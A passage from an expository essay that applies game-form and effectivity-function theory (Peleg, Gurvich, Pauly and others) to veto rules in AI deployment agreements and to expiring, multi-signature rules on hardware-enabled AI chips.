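Gurvich calls a game form tight if it has no such gaps. For every coalition and every set of outcomes, either the coalition is effective for the set or the remaining parties are effective for its complement. Parties then gain no power from seeing earlier moves, because anyone who could defeat a coalition with a fixed action still can. Similarly, *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* (2022) notes that in a tight form with two parties, neither needs to base its action on the other's known action, at least when their interests are directly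 opposed. The veto cards above also give a tight form. Gurvich reports that the form is tight whenever the total resistance (here 5) exceeds the number of cards (here 4) by exactly one.

Any finite procedure in which the parties move one at a time and see all earlier moves is tight. To see why, suppose we are given a coalition and a set of outcomes. Working backwards from the end, we mark each final position whose outcome is in the set. We mark a position where a coalition member moves if at least one move leads to a marked position, and a position where an outsider moves if every move does. If the starting position is marked, the coalition can force an outcome in the set. Otherwise, the outsiders can keep play in unmarked positions and so force an outcome outside the set.

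Gurvich proves the more exact result that a game form comes from such a procedure if and only if it is tight and rectangular. A game form is rectangular if, whenever two combinations of actions lead to the same outcome, so does every combination in which each party takes its action from one of those two. The simultaneous signature vote is tight but not rectangular, because a refusal by the developer alone and a refusal by the auditor alone both lead to h, but the two combinations can be mixed so that everyone signs. *A three-person deterministic graphical game without Nash equilibria* (2016) likewise states that every finite chess-like game structure has a tight game form.

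Some agreements therefore cannot work as sequential sign-off with open moves. Under the four clauses, the developer and the auditor cannot force a full release, but the regulator cannot block one either. Because of this gap, any open sequence of decisions, whatever its order, gives somebody a power that the agreement didn't grant, so it cannot represent the table.

They could keep the table and use simultaneous, sealed submissions, or they could decide for themselves who gets the missing powers. The lawyer's larger table has no gaps, and a simple open procedure represents it: the auditor announces whether it blocks full release, the regulator announces whether it blocks limited release, and the developer picks from what is left. The second option seems better if the parties expect to read one another's reports anyway. Even when the order of moves doesn't change the powers, it can affect whether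 the game has an equilibrium, which also depends on preferences.

### Infinitely many outcomes

An agreement can have infinitely many possible outcomes, for example if the parties may choose any future day for a release. Peleg's theorem covers this case, provided that all the parties together can force every nonempty set of outcomes, and so can agree on any particular day.

The logician Marc Pauly developed coalition logic, a formal language for statements about what groups can bring about. Pauly also tried to characterise the effectivity functions that come from game forms, in a related theorem that needed a correction. Instead of assuming that the parties could reach every outcome, Pauly had the functions also list sets for the empty coalition. These are the sets that will contain the outcome whatever anybody does.

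Pauly called an effectivity function playable if it meets five conditions. It must be monotonic and superadditive, every coalition must be effective for the full set of outcomes, and no coalition can be effective for the empty set. The whole group must also be effective for any set unless the empty coalition is effective for that set's complement. According to Pauly's theorem, every playable function has a game form.

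Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini found a counterexample in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*. It has one party, and its outcomes are the natural numbers, which we can think of as the number of days until release. The party is effective for every infinite set of numbers but no finite set. The empty coalition is effective for every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. This function meets all of Pauly's conditions, but no game form can produce it. In a game form with only one party, each action leads to a single outcome, say day 40, so the party would be effective for the finite set {40}.

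The mistake in Pauly's proof concerns the empty coalition. To show that a coalition keeps its powers, the proof has the coalition's members choose suitable actions, but the empty coalition has no members.

Goranko and colleagues define true playability by adding the condition that the sets for which the empty coalition is effective include a smallest one, contained in all the others. In a game form, this is the set of outcomes that can actually occur. The counterexample has no smallest set, because one can always leave out another day. The condition is equivalent to requiring that whenever the whole group can force a set, it can also force some single outcome in it. Adding it corrects the theorem, so an effectivity function comes from a game form if and only if it is truly playable.

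Kroupa and Teheux derive the corrected theorem from Peleg's. They first remove the outcomes that can never occur and show that the whole group can force every nonempty set of the remaining outcomes. They then use Peleg's construction to build the game form. When the list of outcomes is finite, every playable function is truly playable, so tables for r, l and h need no extra check.

Goranko and colleagues also describe a repair for infinite lists of outcomes. In one of their examples, each of two parties can exclude only finitely many outcomes. Together they can confine the outcome to certain infinite sets, but never to a finite one. If the outcomes were release dates, the two could ensure a release on a Monday but could not choose which Monday. No game form with only these two parties gives them exactly these powers. Adding a third party, the "decider", who settles what the others leave open,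 produces a game form that gives the original two exactly these powers, both individually and together. In a deployment agreement, the decider might be a court that sets the date, in which case the drafters should have listed the court as a party.

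## When every combination of preferences has an equilibrium

A procedure can match its table of powers exactly and still have no equilibrium for some preferences. Under those preferences, whatever the parties do, at least one would have done better with a different action. In a deployment agreement, somebody would then always have a reason to reopen the decision.

A game form is Nash consistent if it has a Nash equilibrium for every preference profile. *Strategic Social Choice* (Peleg and Peters, 2010) treats this as the minimum requirement for a stable society. The requirement is modest because it considers only changes by one party at a time and doesn't require the equilibrium to produce a good outcome.

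### Gibbard's paradox

The example of the two people with white and blue shirts shows how a procedure can fail this test. With the preferences given earlier, person 1 prefers either match (WW or BB) to either mismatch (WB or BW, with person 1's shirt first), and person 2 prefers either mismatch to either match.

Suppose they choose at the same time. If both wear white (WW), person 2 would rather have worn blue. At WB, person 1 would rather have worn blue. At BB, person 2 would rather have worn white, and at BW, person 1 would rather have worn white. So none of the four outcomes is an equilibrium. Peleg identifies this as matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The case is basically due to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *A Pareto-consistent libertarian claim* (1974), and economists call it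 Gibbard's paradox.

Peleg proves that no procedure can give both people the same rights and also have an equilibrium. Suppose that a game form gives each person control of their own shirt colour and nothing more, and that it has an equilibrium for these preferences.

- If the shirts match at the equilibrium, consider person 1's action. Person 1 is not effective for {WW, BB}, so this action cannot guarantee a match. Person 2 therefore has some reply that makes the shirts differ, and prefers either of the resulting outcomes to any match.
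- If the shirts differ, consider person 2's action. Person 2 is not effective for {WB, BW}, so person 1 has some reply that makes the shirts match, and prefers that.

Either way somebody gains by changing, so the supposed equilibrium isn't one. The proof uses only the table of powers, so it applies to every procedure with that table.

Letting person 2 choose second does produce an equilibrium, in which person 2 plans to wear the opposite colour and person 1 wears white. But moving second also gives person 2 extra powers, as the previous section showed. Peleg doesn't regard the missing equilibrium as a paradox for game theory, because the parties could randomise if they accepted lotteries over outcomes. Otherwise, they can change the constitution.

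Two AI developers could be in the same position. Each decides whether its next model will be open, with weights anyone can download, or closed. The smaller developer wants to match the larger one's choice so that customers will compare the two models directly, and the larger one wants to be different. No pair of release plans is stable, and no joint committee could produce a stable pair while leaving each developer exactly the control it has now.

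### The polar of an effectivity function

The proof depended on what each person could do in reply to the other's action. The polar of an effectivity function records this kind of power. For a coalition T, the polar E\*(T) contains every set of outcomes that shares at least one outcome with each set the remaining parties can force. In symbols, with N for the set of all parties:

E\*(T) = {B : B ∩ C ≠ ∅ for every C in E(N \ T)}.

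If B is in E\*(T), the others cannot keep T from reaching B. In a game form, this means that for every joint action of the others, T has a reply, possibly different for each action, that puts the outcome in B. Under E, T instead needs a single action that puts the outcome in B whatever the others do.

Person 2 can force {WW, BW} by choosing white and {WB, BB} by choosing blue. A set in person 1's polar, E\*(1), must contain at least one outcome from each of these, which gives four smallest sets. The calculation for person 2 is the same with the roles exchanged.

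| Person | Smallest sets under E | Further smallest sets under the polar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {WW, WB} and {BW, BB} | {WW, BB} and {WB, BW} |
| 2 | {WW, BW} and {WB, BB} | {WW, BB} and {WB, BW} |

The polar adds "the shirts match" and "the shirts differ" to each person's powers. Person 2 cannot prevent person 1 from getting a match, and person 1 cannot prevent person 2 from getting a mismatch, but no outcome is both a match and a mismatch. A superadditive table of powers never gives separate parties powers that conflict like this. Its polar can, because it describes each person's powers as if that person moved last, and they cannot both move last.

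### The characterisation

Peleg, Peters and Storcken (2002), in *Nash consistent representation of constitutions*, proved that such clashes are the only obstacle. Suppose that the list of outcomes is finite and the effectivity function E is monotonic and superadditive. Then E has a Nash consistent representation if and only if the following condition holds:

If B₁ is in E\*(1), B₂ is in E\*(2), and so on up to Bₙ in E\*(n), then B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ … ∩ Bₙ contains at least one outcome.

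The condition concerns only the polars of single parties, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand changes of strategy by one party at a time. It requires that the other parties can sufficiently limit what any one party can achieve. If each party could reach its favourite set of outcomes by moving last, and these sets had no outcome in common, some party would always want to move again.

The condition is necessary because, in an equilibrium with outcome x, no party j can get an outcome it prefers to x by changing only its own action. Whatever j does, the others' equilibrium actions keep the outcome in the set of outcomes that j likes no better than x, so the others are effective for that set. This holds for every party j.

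Now suppose the condition fails, so some sets B₁, …, Bₙ, one from each party's polar, have no outcome in common. Give each party j preferences that rank everything in Bⱼ above everything outside it. Any outcome x lies outside at least one of these sets, say Bⱼ. If x were an equilibrium outcome, the other parties could force an outcome that j ranks no higher than x, and all such outcomes lie outside Bⱼ. But Bⱼ is in j's polar, so it shares an outcome with every set the others can force. This is a contradiction, so no representation has an equilibrium for these preferences.

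### A procedure that achieves it

The other direction takes two steps. First, for every preference profile, we need an outcome x such that, for each party, the other parties can restrict the result to outcomes that party likes no better than x.

Now let Bⱼ be the set of all outcomes y for which the others can hold party j to outcomes no better than y. If the others can force a set C, and y is j's favourite outcome in C, then by forcing C they hold j to outcomes no better than y, so y is in both Bⱼ and C. Bⱼ therefore meets every set the others can force, which means it belongs to j's polar. This is true for every party j, so the condition applies, and some outcome x lies in all the sets B₁, …, Bₙ.

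The second step is a procedure in which the parties can agree on x and hold one another to it. The construction in the previous section doesn't quite achieve this, because each party names only one coalition and one set. Suppose everyone names the whole group with {x}, and one party then changes its submission. The group fails to form, and the others have submitted no fallback. All outcomes become possible again, and the party that changed its submission may gain.

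Peleg and Peters therefore have each party submit a full plan. For every group the party belongs to, the plan names a coalition inside that group and a set for which the coalition is effective. The procedure first puts together parties whose plans for the whole group are identical. It then compares the plans that the members of each smaller group made for that group, and continues until no group splits further. The numbers and picking rules work as before.

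To support x as an equilibrium outcome, every party submits a plan that names the whole group with {x}. The plan also specifies that if a party j is missing, the remaining parties will form a coalition and insist on outcomes that j likes no better than x. If j submits something else, the others' plans still agree, so their coalition forms and j gains nothing.

Such plans can create an equilibrium in the shirt example. Suppose that person 1 ranks the outcomes WW, BW, BB, WB and person 2 ranks them WB, BW, WW, BB. If they choose shirts at the same time, there is again no equilibrium. With plans, they can settle on BW, the second choice of both. If person 1 backs out, person 2 wears blue to rule out WW, the only outcome that person 1 prefers to BW. Likewise, if person 2 backs out, person 1 wears blue to rule out WB. Neither needs any new power to do this.

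Two people who are never indifferent between outcomes have 576 possible preference profiles. Simultaneous choice has no equilibrium in 72 of them, and the procedure with plans has none in 32. In those 32, one person prefers both matching outcomes to both mismatches and the other prefers the reverse, and no procedure with the same table has an equilibrium.

### The table isn't always enough

With two parties, if a table is stable, so is every procedure that has that table. *Polynomial algorithms computing two lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games* (2021) restates an old theorem that a two-party game form has an equilibrium for all preferences exactly when it is tight, meaning that its effectivity function equals its own polar. If the form isn't tight, one can divide the outcomes into wins for one party and wins for the other so that whoever replies last wins, as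 in the shirts example.

According to *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms*, tight two-party forms always have an equilibrium in which one party can find its action from its own preferences alone.

With three parties, the theorem of Peleg and colleagues guarantees that some procedure for the table is Nash consistent, but others may not be. *A three-person deterministic graphical game without Nash equilibria* includes a tight game form with only two actions for each party that has no equilibrium for some preferences. Because the form is tight, its table equals its polar and is superadditive, so the table meets the theorem's condition. A different procedure would therefore give the same three parties the same powers and always have an equilibrium.

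With three parties, every combination of preferences can also have an equilibrium when the game form isn't tight. An earlier paper claimed that tightness was necessary, but there is a counterexample, again with two actions for each party. The four-clause agreement from the previous sections isn't tight either, but it meets the condition because every set in each single party's polar contains h. Anyone drafting an agreement for three or more parties therefore has to check the procedure as well as the table.

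The procedure also affects which outcomes are stable. Peleg and Peters show that their version with plans has the largest possible set of equilibrium outcomes, since it includes every equilibrium outcome of every other representation. This can be a drawback. In the kingmaker example, any two parties can force any outcome, so with plans every outcome is an equilibrium outcome whatever the parties want. The original kingmaker procedure has the same table but gives a much narrower prediction, because its equilibrium outcome is always a favourite of one of the two possible kings.

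### A marriage in which everyone has a veto

Peleg and Holzman's survey, *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms*, uses the marriage example to show that individual rights and stability can coexist, though the shirts example might suggest otherwise. Angelina may marry Edwin (e), marry the judge (j) or stay single (s), and each of the three people can refuse to marry.

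The polars take only a few lines:

- Angelina and Edwin together can force {s} or {e}. A set in the judge's polar must therefore contain both s and e.
- Angelina and the judge together can force {s} or {j}, so a set in Edwin's polar must contain both s and j.
- The two men together can force {s} but neither marriage, so a set in Angelina's polar must contain s.

Every set in every polar contains s, so the condition holds and a Nash consistent representation exists. The table has the same structure as the lawyer's larger table for the four-clause agreement, with "hold" in place of "single".

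A simple procedure is enough here. Angelina names one man or nobody, and at the same time each man writes down whether he would accept. If the man she names has accepted, they marry, and otherwise she stays single. For any preferences, there is an equilibrium in which each man accepts exactly when he would rather marry Angelina than see her single, and she names her favourite among those who accept, or nobody if she prefers to stay single. Any man she names has no reason to refuse, the other men cannot change the result, and Angelina cannot do better given who accepts.

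The example also shows how easy it is to leave a necessary right off the list. Peleg and Peters first give the two men no joint right. Each man can still keep Angelina from marrying him, but the table doesn't make the pair effective for {s}. This violates superadditivity, so no procedure represents the table. They fix it by giving the two men together the right to remain single, which makes them effective for {s}.

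### How much must the others be able to block?

Peleg and Holzman summarise the condition by saying that individual rights should be "weak", meaning they exclude only a few outcomes. This is helpful, but a party can be hard to contain even without a veto.

This is easiest to see when a coalition's power depends only on how many outcomes it excludes, not which ones. Let v(T) be the largest number of outcomes that coalition T can exclude, and let m be the total number of outcomes. The parties other than j can exclude up to v(N \ j) outcomes, so j can avoid any m − 1 − v(N \ j) outcomes by moving last. Peleg and Peters prove, in an equivalent form, that such a table has a Nash consistent representation exactly when the sum of m − 1 − v(N \ j) over all parties j is less than m.

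Suppose three parties choose among six proposals. No party can exclude anything alone, any two can exclude any three proposals, and all three together can choose whatever they like. Each party can avoid 6 − 1 − 3 = 2 proposals by moving last. The sum over the three parties is 6, and the condition requires a sum less than 6, so the table fails it.

Suppose party 1 dislikes proposals 1 and 2, party 2 dislikes 3 and 4, and party 3 dislikes 5 and 6. Whatever the outcome, one party dislikes it. To prevent that party from getting an outcome it prefers, the other two would have to exclude the four proposals it doesn't dislike, but they can exclude only three. So the party has a profitable reply and no equilibrium exists, even though nobody in this example has a veto. If any two parties could exclude four proposals, the total would be 3 and the table would pass, even if each party could also exclude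 one proposal alone.

A similar test works for a continuous range of outcomes. Peleg and Peters imagine three parties who must choose a site for a public facility in a city of one square kilometre. No party can rule out any area alone, but each pair can rule out an area up to some limit. If preferences vary continuously across the city, a Nash consistent representation exists exactly when the three pairs' limits add up to at least two square kilometres. If the pairs have equal power, each must be able to rule out two thirds of the city.

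With infinitely many outcomes, the polar condition alone no longer guarantees an equilibrium. In another of their examples, which we can read as choosing a date in a year, any two parties can confine the date to any closed set that covers more than a third of the year. One party wants the latest possible date, another wants the earliest, and the third wants to be as far as possible from the middle of the year. For the others to contain each of the first two parties, the date must fall strictly between one third and two thirds of the way through the year. For the others to contain the third party, it must fall before the one-third point or after the two-thirds point. No date meets both requirements, even though any three sets from the parties' polars have a date in common.

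The problem arises because two parties can force only sets that cover more than a third of the year. If they could also force sets that cover exactly a third, the date one third of the way through the year would be an equilibrium outcome. Peleg and Peters rule out the problem by requiring that, if the others can force the outcome into every neighbourhood of a closed set, however small, they can also force it into the set itself.

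## Choosing what happens after a veto

In the marriage example, everyone knew that Angelina would stay single after a refusal. Deployment agreements often specify who may block a full release but not what happens next. The fallback is the outcome that applies when somebody blocks a release, or the rule for choosing that outcome. An agreement without a fallback can be free of contradictions and still leave the parties with no stable decision.

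### A veto that settles nothing

Suppose the developer (1), the auditor (2) and the regulator (3) agree that any of them can block full release (r). No single party or pair has any power over the choice between limited release (l) and hold (h), but all three together can bring about any outcome. Each party and each pair is then effective for {l, h} and for the full set {r, l, h}.

This table is monotonic and superadditive, so some game form represents it. In one such game form, each party signs or refuses, and also writes down 0 or 1. If all three sign, the outcome is r. If anyone refuses, the three numbers are added up. An even sum gives l and an odd sum gives h. Any party can prevent r by refusing, but no party or pair can force l or force h, because anyone outside it can change whether the sum is even or odd.

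Suppose the developer likes l best and the auditor likes h best. Whatever the others do, the developer can refuse to sign and write the number that produces l. The auditor can always produce h in the same way. In an equilibrium neither would want to change its action, so the outcome would have to be both l and h, which is impossible.

A different procedure wouldn't help. The auditor and the regulator together are not effective for {r, h}, so none of their joint actions rules out l, and the developer always has a reply that produces it. The developer and the regulator can't rule out h either, so the auditor always has a reply that produces it. Both {l} and {h} lie in every single party's polar but have no outcome in common, so by the polar condition from the previous section, the table has no Nash consistent representation.

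This failure is common. The others can't keep a party from reaching l or h, so an equilibrium outcome must be at least as good as both for every party. That requires all three parties to rank r first, or all three to agree on which of l and h is better. Only 60 of the 216 preference profiles without indifference meet this requirement. In the other 156, no procedure with these powers has an equilibrium.

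The parties could randomise. If all three refuse and toss coins to choose their numbers, no single party can gain by doing something else, and the system gets a limited release with probability one half. A regulator would probably struggle to defend that in public.

If an agreement doesn't specify what happens after a veto, the parties may not discover that they assumed different fallbacks until somebody has used the veto. One reading is that the system stays where it is if nobody acts. But the developer's lawyer could argue that the veto covers only full release, so the developer may still choose a limited one.

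### Three possible fallbacks

Each of the following fallbacks keeps the original veto, so any party can block r and only all three together can force it. They differ in who controls l and h.

| Fallback | Who can force l | Who can force h | Smallest sets in single parties' polars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only all three together | Only all three together | {l} and {h} for each party |
| Any party can force a hold | Only all three together | Any party | {h} for each party |
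| The developer picks | The developer | The developer | {l} and {h} for the developer, {l, h} for the others |
| Any two parties pick | Any two parties | Any two parties | {l, h} for each party |

If any party can force a hold, a simple procedure is for each party to name r, l or h. If all three name the same outcome, it happens, and otherwise the system is on hold. Every single party and every pair is effective for exactly the sets that contain h. Every set in a single party's polar must also contain h, because it must share an outcome with {h}, which the other two parties can force. The polar condition holds because h is in every set in each party's polar. All three parties naming h is always an equilibrium, since no one can change the result alone.

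This fallback gives each party a veto over limited release, which the original agreement didn't. If that gives each party too much power, the drafters can let any two parties force a hold together but no party force one alone. Every set in each individual party's polar still contains h, so some procedure with these weaker powers has an equilibrium whatever the parties' preferences.

Suppose the developer picks the fallback. Each party then signs or refuses, and the developer also writes down l or h. If all three sign, the outcome is r. Otherwise, it is whatever the developer wrote. The developer is effective for {l} and for {h}, alone or with one other party. The auditor and the regulator are effective only for {l, h} and the full set, whether they act alone or together.

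The polar condition holds. The developer and the regulator can together force either {l} or {h}, so every set in the auditor's polar must contain both l and h. The same is true of the regulator's polar. A set in the developer's polar needs only one of the two, and the other parties' sets also contain that outcome. For any preferences, there is an equilibrium in which the developer writes down whichever of l and h it prefers, and each party signs only if it prefers r to the outcome written down.

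*Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* includes a similar voting rule that needs fewer signatures. One voter has two votes, two others have one each, and full power takes three votes. If the developer has the two votes and r is the outcome that needs support, the developer gets its first choice whenever that is l or h. If its first choice is r, it gets r only if at least one other party prefers r to the developer's second choice. Otherwise, the second choice happens. The auditor alone can no longer block r, but for all strict preferences the rule has an equilibrium from which no group can deviate in a way that benefits all its members.

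If any two parties can pick the fallback, each party signs or refuses to sign, and also votes for l or h. If all three sign, the outcome is r. Otherwise, the majority vote decides between l and h. Two parties can force l or h by voting for it together while one of them refuses to sign, but a single party can force only {l, h}. Every set in a single party's polar must meet both {l} and {h}, so it contains both outcomes and the condition holds. The parties are in equilibrium if each votes for whichever of l and h it prefers and signs only if it prefers r to the winner of that vote.

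The choice of fallback can matter as much as the veto itself. Suppose the developer ranks full release first, limited release second and a hold last, while the auditor and the regulator both have the reverse ranking. If full release is vetoed and the developer picks the fallback, the system gets a limited release. It stays on hold if any party can force a hold, or if the parties decide by honest majority vote. If the auditor comes to prefer limited release to a hold, the majority vote changes to limited release, but the regulator can still force a hold under the rule that lets any party do so.

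A developer that expects objections to full release should therefore care a great deal about who controls limited release, and so should an auditor whose veto covers only r.

All three fallbacks pass because their tables, like those of the tight game forms described earlier, have no gaps. Each table is superadditive and equal to its own polar, which Peleg and Holzman call maximal. The original veto had a gap at {l} and {h} because no single party or pair could force either one, yet the remaining parties couldn't prevent it.

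### Chips that wait for signatures

A machine that enforces an agreement needs an instruction for what to do after a refusal, though people can sometimes improvise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such machines in the form of security systems built into AI chips. These would let governments and companies make commitments about how they use the chips and prove that they are keeping them.

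Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could read all the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip. The guarantee processor could sign statements about the AI chip's work, for example that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the details. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and could also disable the AI chip permanently.

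The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as blocking training runs above some size or letting a powerful model run only with particular safeguards. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. The processor would accept new rules only with valid cryptographic signatures, much as a phone accepts software only from its manufacturer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a short program that counts the valid signatures on an update, ignores duplicates and accepts the update once there are enough.

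Such a system can't rely on an order to stop, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the order. Petrie and colleagues therefore argue that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. The designers then have to choose a fallback, which is what the chip does when no renewal arrives.

Nobody has built the full system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but think that very strong physical security could take several years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies guarantee processors as needing research and development. Ansari considers training runs that require several parties' signatures speculative, since they have no prototype, and lists how to handle a signatory who doesn't respond as an open question. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China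 Verification of Frontier AI*, write that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

Even so, the proposal is useful here because its designers considered refusals in unusual detail. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) see such hardware as a way to let permitted work continue in monitored data centres, where the last resort would otherwise be to shut down the whole facility.

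### Rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider rules set jointly by several major states or blocs, the "approvers". In their basic design, a new set of rules needs every approver's signature. Each set expires after a limited time, for example three months, and the chip then locks unless its owner has installed an update.

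Aarne and Petrie's designs are easy to express as effectivity functions, although Aarne and Petrie don't use them. Suppose there are three approvers and three outcomes: new rules, old rules and locked chips. If there is no separate way to extend the old rules, keeping them also takes all three signatures. Any approver can then lock the chips by refusing to sign anything. The table of powers is the same as for the fallback in which any party can force a hold, with "locked" in place of h.

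Bargaining power goes to the state that would suffer least from a lock. That might be a state with few AI data centres, or one with a large stock of older chips that don't need signatures. It can credibly threaten to withhold its signature unless it gets concessions, because the others would lose more. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips and could then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

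They also argue that when every approver must sign, the most risk-tolerant one determines how strict the rules are, since it can refuse any new restriction. This seems right if a refusal leaves the old rules in force. But if a refusal locks the chips, a cautious state can also threaten to refuse unless the rules are made stricter. The outcome then depends on how much each state minds a lock, and the cautious state may mind it less.

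How long the rules last determines how often these confrontations can happen. Rules that last three months create four deadlines a year. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly, and that lifetimes could grow as the software became more reliable. Longer lifetimes create fewer opportunities for threats but let owners delay installing a needed restriction for longer.

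In a related scheme, states bind their own chips to rules for a fixed period. Petrie and colleagues describe a way to soften the deadlines: each state could promise to renew its commitment some time before the old one ran out. If a state missed its renewal, the others would have warning while the existing rules still applied.

Some people may want every approver to be able to lock the chips. Aarne and Petrie give the argument that AI development could affect all of humanity, so it should continue only with the consent of all major stakeholders. They think this would be more workable if the veto covered chips for research and development but let chips that run existing models keep operating, particularly in critical systems. Otherwise a dispute about future models could shut down a hospital's software.

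### Extending the old rules

To keep a single refusal from locking the chips, the approvers can let a subset of themselves extend the old rules. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring either one signature or a majority for an extension.

If one signature is enough, any approver can force the old rules to continue, and no approver can threaten a lock. The table is the same as the one in which any party can force a hold, with "old rules" in place of h. Refusing to sign new rules therefore helps whoever likes the old ones best. If the old rules are permissive, the country with the leading AI companies may be happy to extend them indefinitely, however worried the others are. Requiring only one signature would also create an enforcement problem, because a state could more easily extend the old rules secretly for its own chips while the others adopted new ones.

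When extending the old rules requires signatures from a majority of three approvers, any two can keep the old rules by signing or lock the chips by refusing to sign, and one alone can do neither. These are the same powers as in the fallback where any two parties pick between l and h.

Under the majority requirement, a lone refuser can still block new rules, but it needs a partner to threaten anything worse. Hostage-taking remains possible because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, two approvers could join forces and make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome this if the two used their leverage to obtain a fairer share of AI's benefits or higher safety standards.

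### A baseline that nobody can take away

A chip with expired rules could revert to a permanent baseline ruleset that still allows some kinds of computation, instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It might allow any work on a small cluster of chips whose outside connection is too slow for the cluster to join a larger one. It might also allow specific tasks that authorities have already signed as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards.

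A baseline makes a refusal less threatening, but more so for some states than others. A state that mostly runs approved models could carry on much as before, while a state that trains new frontier models would have to stop. The first state therefore loses little by refusing to sign and can press the second for concessions. Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would still find an indefinite halt to their frontier research unacceptable.

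For everyone else, a generous baseline might make an extension procedure unnecessary. It could also make voting more acceptable, since a state that lost a vote on new rules could reject them and let its chips revert to the baseline.

How much to allow is hard to decide. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a high baseline would leave the rules with little force, while a very low one would be almost the same as none. Ansari describes a related licensing scheme in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. An owner of 100,000 chips would then keep roughly the computing power of 1,000, and an owner of 100 would keep that of one. A proportional cut therefore leaves large owners with far more computing power than small ones, so they could hold out longer in a dispute. A limit on cluster size would treat owners more equally.

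The baseline's permanence is also its main weakness. If someone finds a security flaw in it, the approvers can't make owners install a fix. Petrie and colleagues raise a similar concern about approving models irrevocably, because people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that early versions of the technology might have to do without a baseline.

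### Rules that can only loosen

Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, a system in which the rules can become more permissive but never stricter. The simplest version lets owners decide whether to install an update. An owner would accept new rules that allowed more and ignore those that allowed less. The chips would never lock, because the old rules would never expire.

If every approver must sign an update, a refusal keeps the existing restrictions in place. This gives bargaining power to the most cautious approver, because everyone who wants to do more needs its signature. A permissive approver gains nothing by threatening to block tighter rules, since owners could ignore those rules.

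This makes the starting rules very important. If they are permissive, cautious states can never get the restrictions they may later want, and their power to refuse further loosening may be of little use. If the rules are strict, cautious states can decide how quickly to relax them. Each side therefore has a strong reason to delay the agreement until it gets the starting rules it wants.

Aarne and Petrie think it might be possible to start with strict rules after a major AI accident that convinced governments of the danger but left them unsure of its extent. The first rules could ban all computation above a moderate limit, and the approvers could then add exceptions for work they found safe. At first, the restricted chips might run only approved models in a few data centres. Research would move to these chips gradually after a general pause in frontier development.

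A ratchet can also fail without anyone refusing to sign. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of capability, so work below the original limit could become dangerous. The approvers might all agree that the limit was now too high, but they could not make owners accept a lower one.

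## Equilibria in which everyone would rather release

A permanent baseline or a well-chosen fallback limits the damage when somebody refuses on purpose, but vetoes can also block a release that nobody wants to block. Suppose that in the signature vote, with only release (r) and hold (h) as outcomes, all three parties prefer release. If all three sign, the system is released. But if two or all three refuse, the system is on hold, and none of those who refused can change that by signing alone.

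Five of the eight combinations of actions here are Nash equilibria, and four of those lead to a hold even though everyone would rather release. The other three combinations have exactly one refusal each, and they are unstable because the lone refuser would rather sign.

An equilibrium can produce a hold that nobody wants under only one of the eight preference profiles, the one in which every party prefers release. It can't produce a release that nobody wants, because any party that prefers a hold can get one by refusing. Parties who want their vetoes mainly as a safeguard may tolerate an occasional unwanted hold.

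### Two vetoes over the same outcome

*Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* gives a short proof that this problem arises whenever two coalitions with no members in common can each veto the same outcome x, whether or not the vetoes work through signatures.

Suppose every party likes x best and is indifferent among all the other outcomes. Let each of the two coalitions use a joint action that rules out x, and let everyone else do anything. The result is some outcome other than x. If one party changes its action, x is still ruled out, because the party belongs to at most one of the coalitions and the other still blocks x. The party can only get another outcome it likes equally, so it gains nothing by changing. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though everyone would prefer x.

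The proof uses only the table of powers, so redesigning the procedure without changing those powers cannot rule out these equilibria. Peleg had already stated the result for two individuals in 1998, as a consequence of work by Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini. All the fallbacks compared in the previous section let each party block full release, so every procedure for them has such an equilibrium under some preferences.

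### Acceptable game forms

In 1978 Hurwicz and Schmeidler asked for procedures without this defect. A game form is acceptable if it is Nash consistent and, whatever the parties' preferences, every equilibrium outcome is Pareto optimal, or efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for everyone.

The kingmaker procedure, in which one party names another to pick the outcome, is acceptable. It is an equilibrium for each possible king to plan to pick its favourite and for the kingmaker to name the one whose pick it likes better. In any equilibrium, the king picks one of its favourites, since otherwise it could pick something better. No other outcome is therefore better for everyone, because none is better for the king.

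An ordinary majority vote between r and h gives the three parties the same powers as the kingmaker procedure, but it isn't acceptable. If all three prefer r but vote for h, no single party can change the result, so the vote is an equilibrium. Majority voting also has an equilibrium in which all three vote for a release that none of them wants, which can't happen when every party has a veto.

Peleg (2002), in *Complete Characterization of Acceptable Game Forms by Effectivity Functions*, worked out which tables of powers have an acceptable procedure. There are two conditions:

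- The table has a Nash consistent representation.
- No two coalitions without common members can veto the same outcome.

The proof above shows that the second condition is necessary. Proving that the two conditions are sufficient takes much more work. *Acceptable representations* (Peleg and Peters, 2010) states the result for three or more parties. With only two parties, an acceptable procedure must let one of them force any outcome alone, so a developer and a regulator could not share power.

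### Two individual vetoes are too many

No acceptable game form lets two individuals each rule out any outcome. Giving each party a veto over a different outcome therefore doesn't avoid the problem, although Peleg's second condition seems to allow it.

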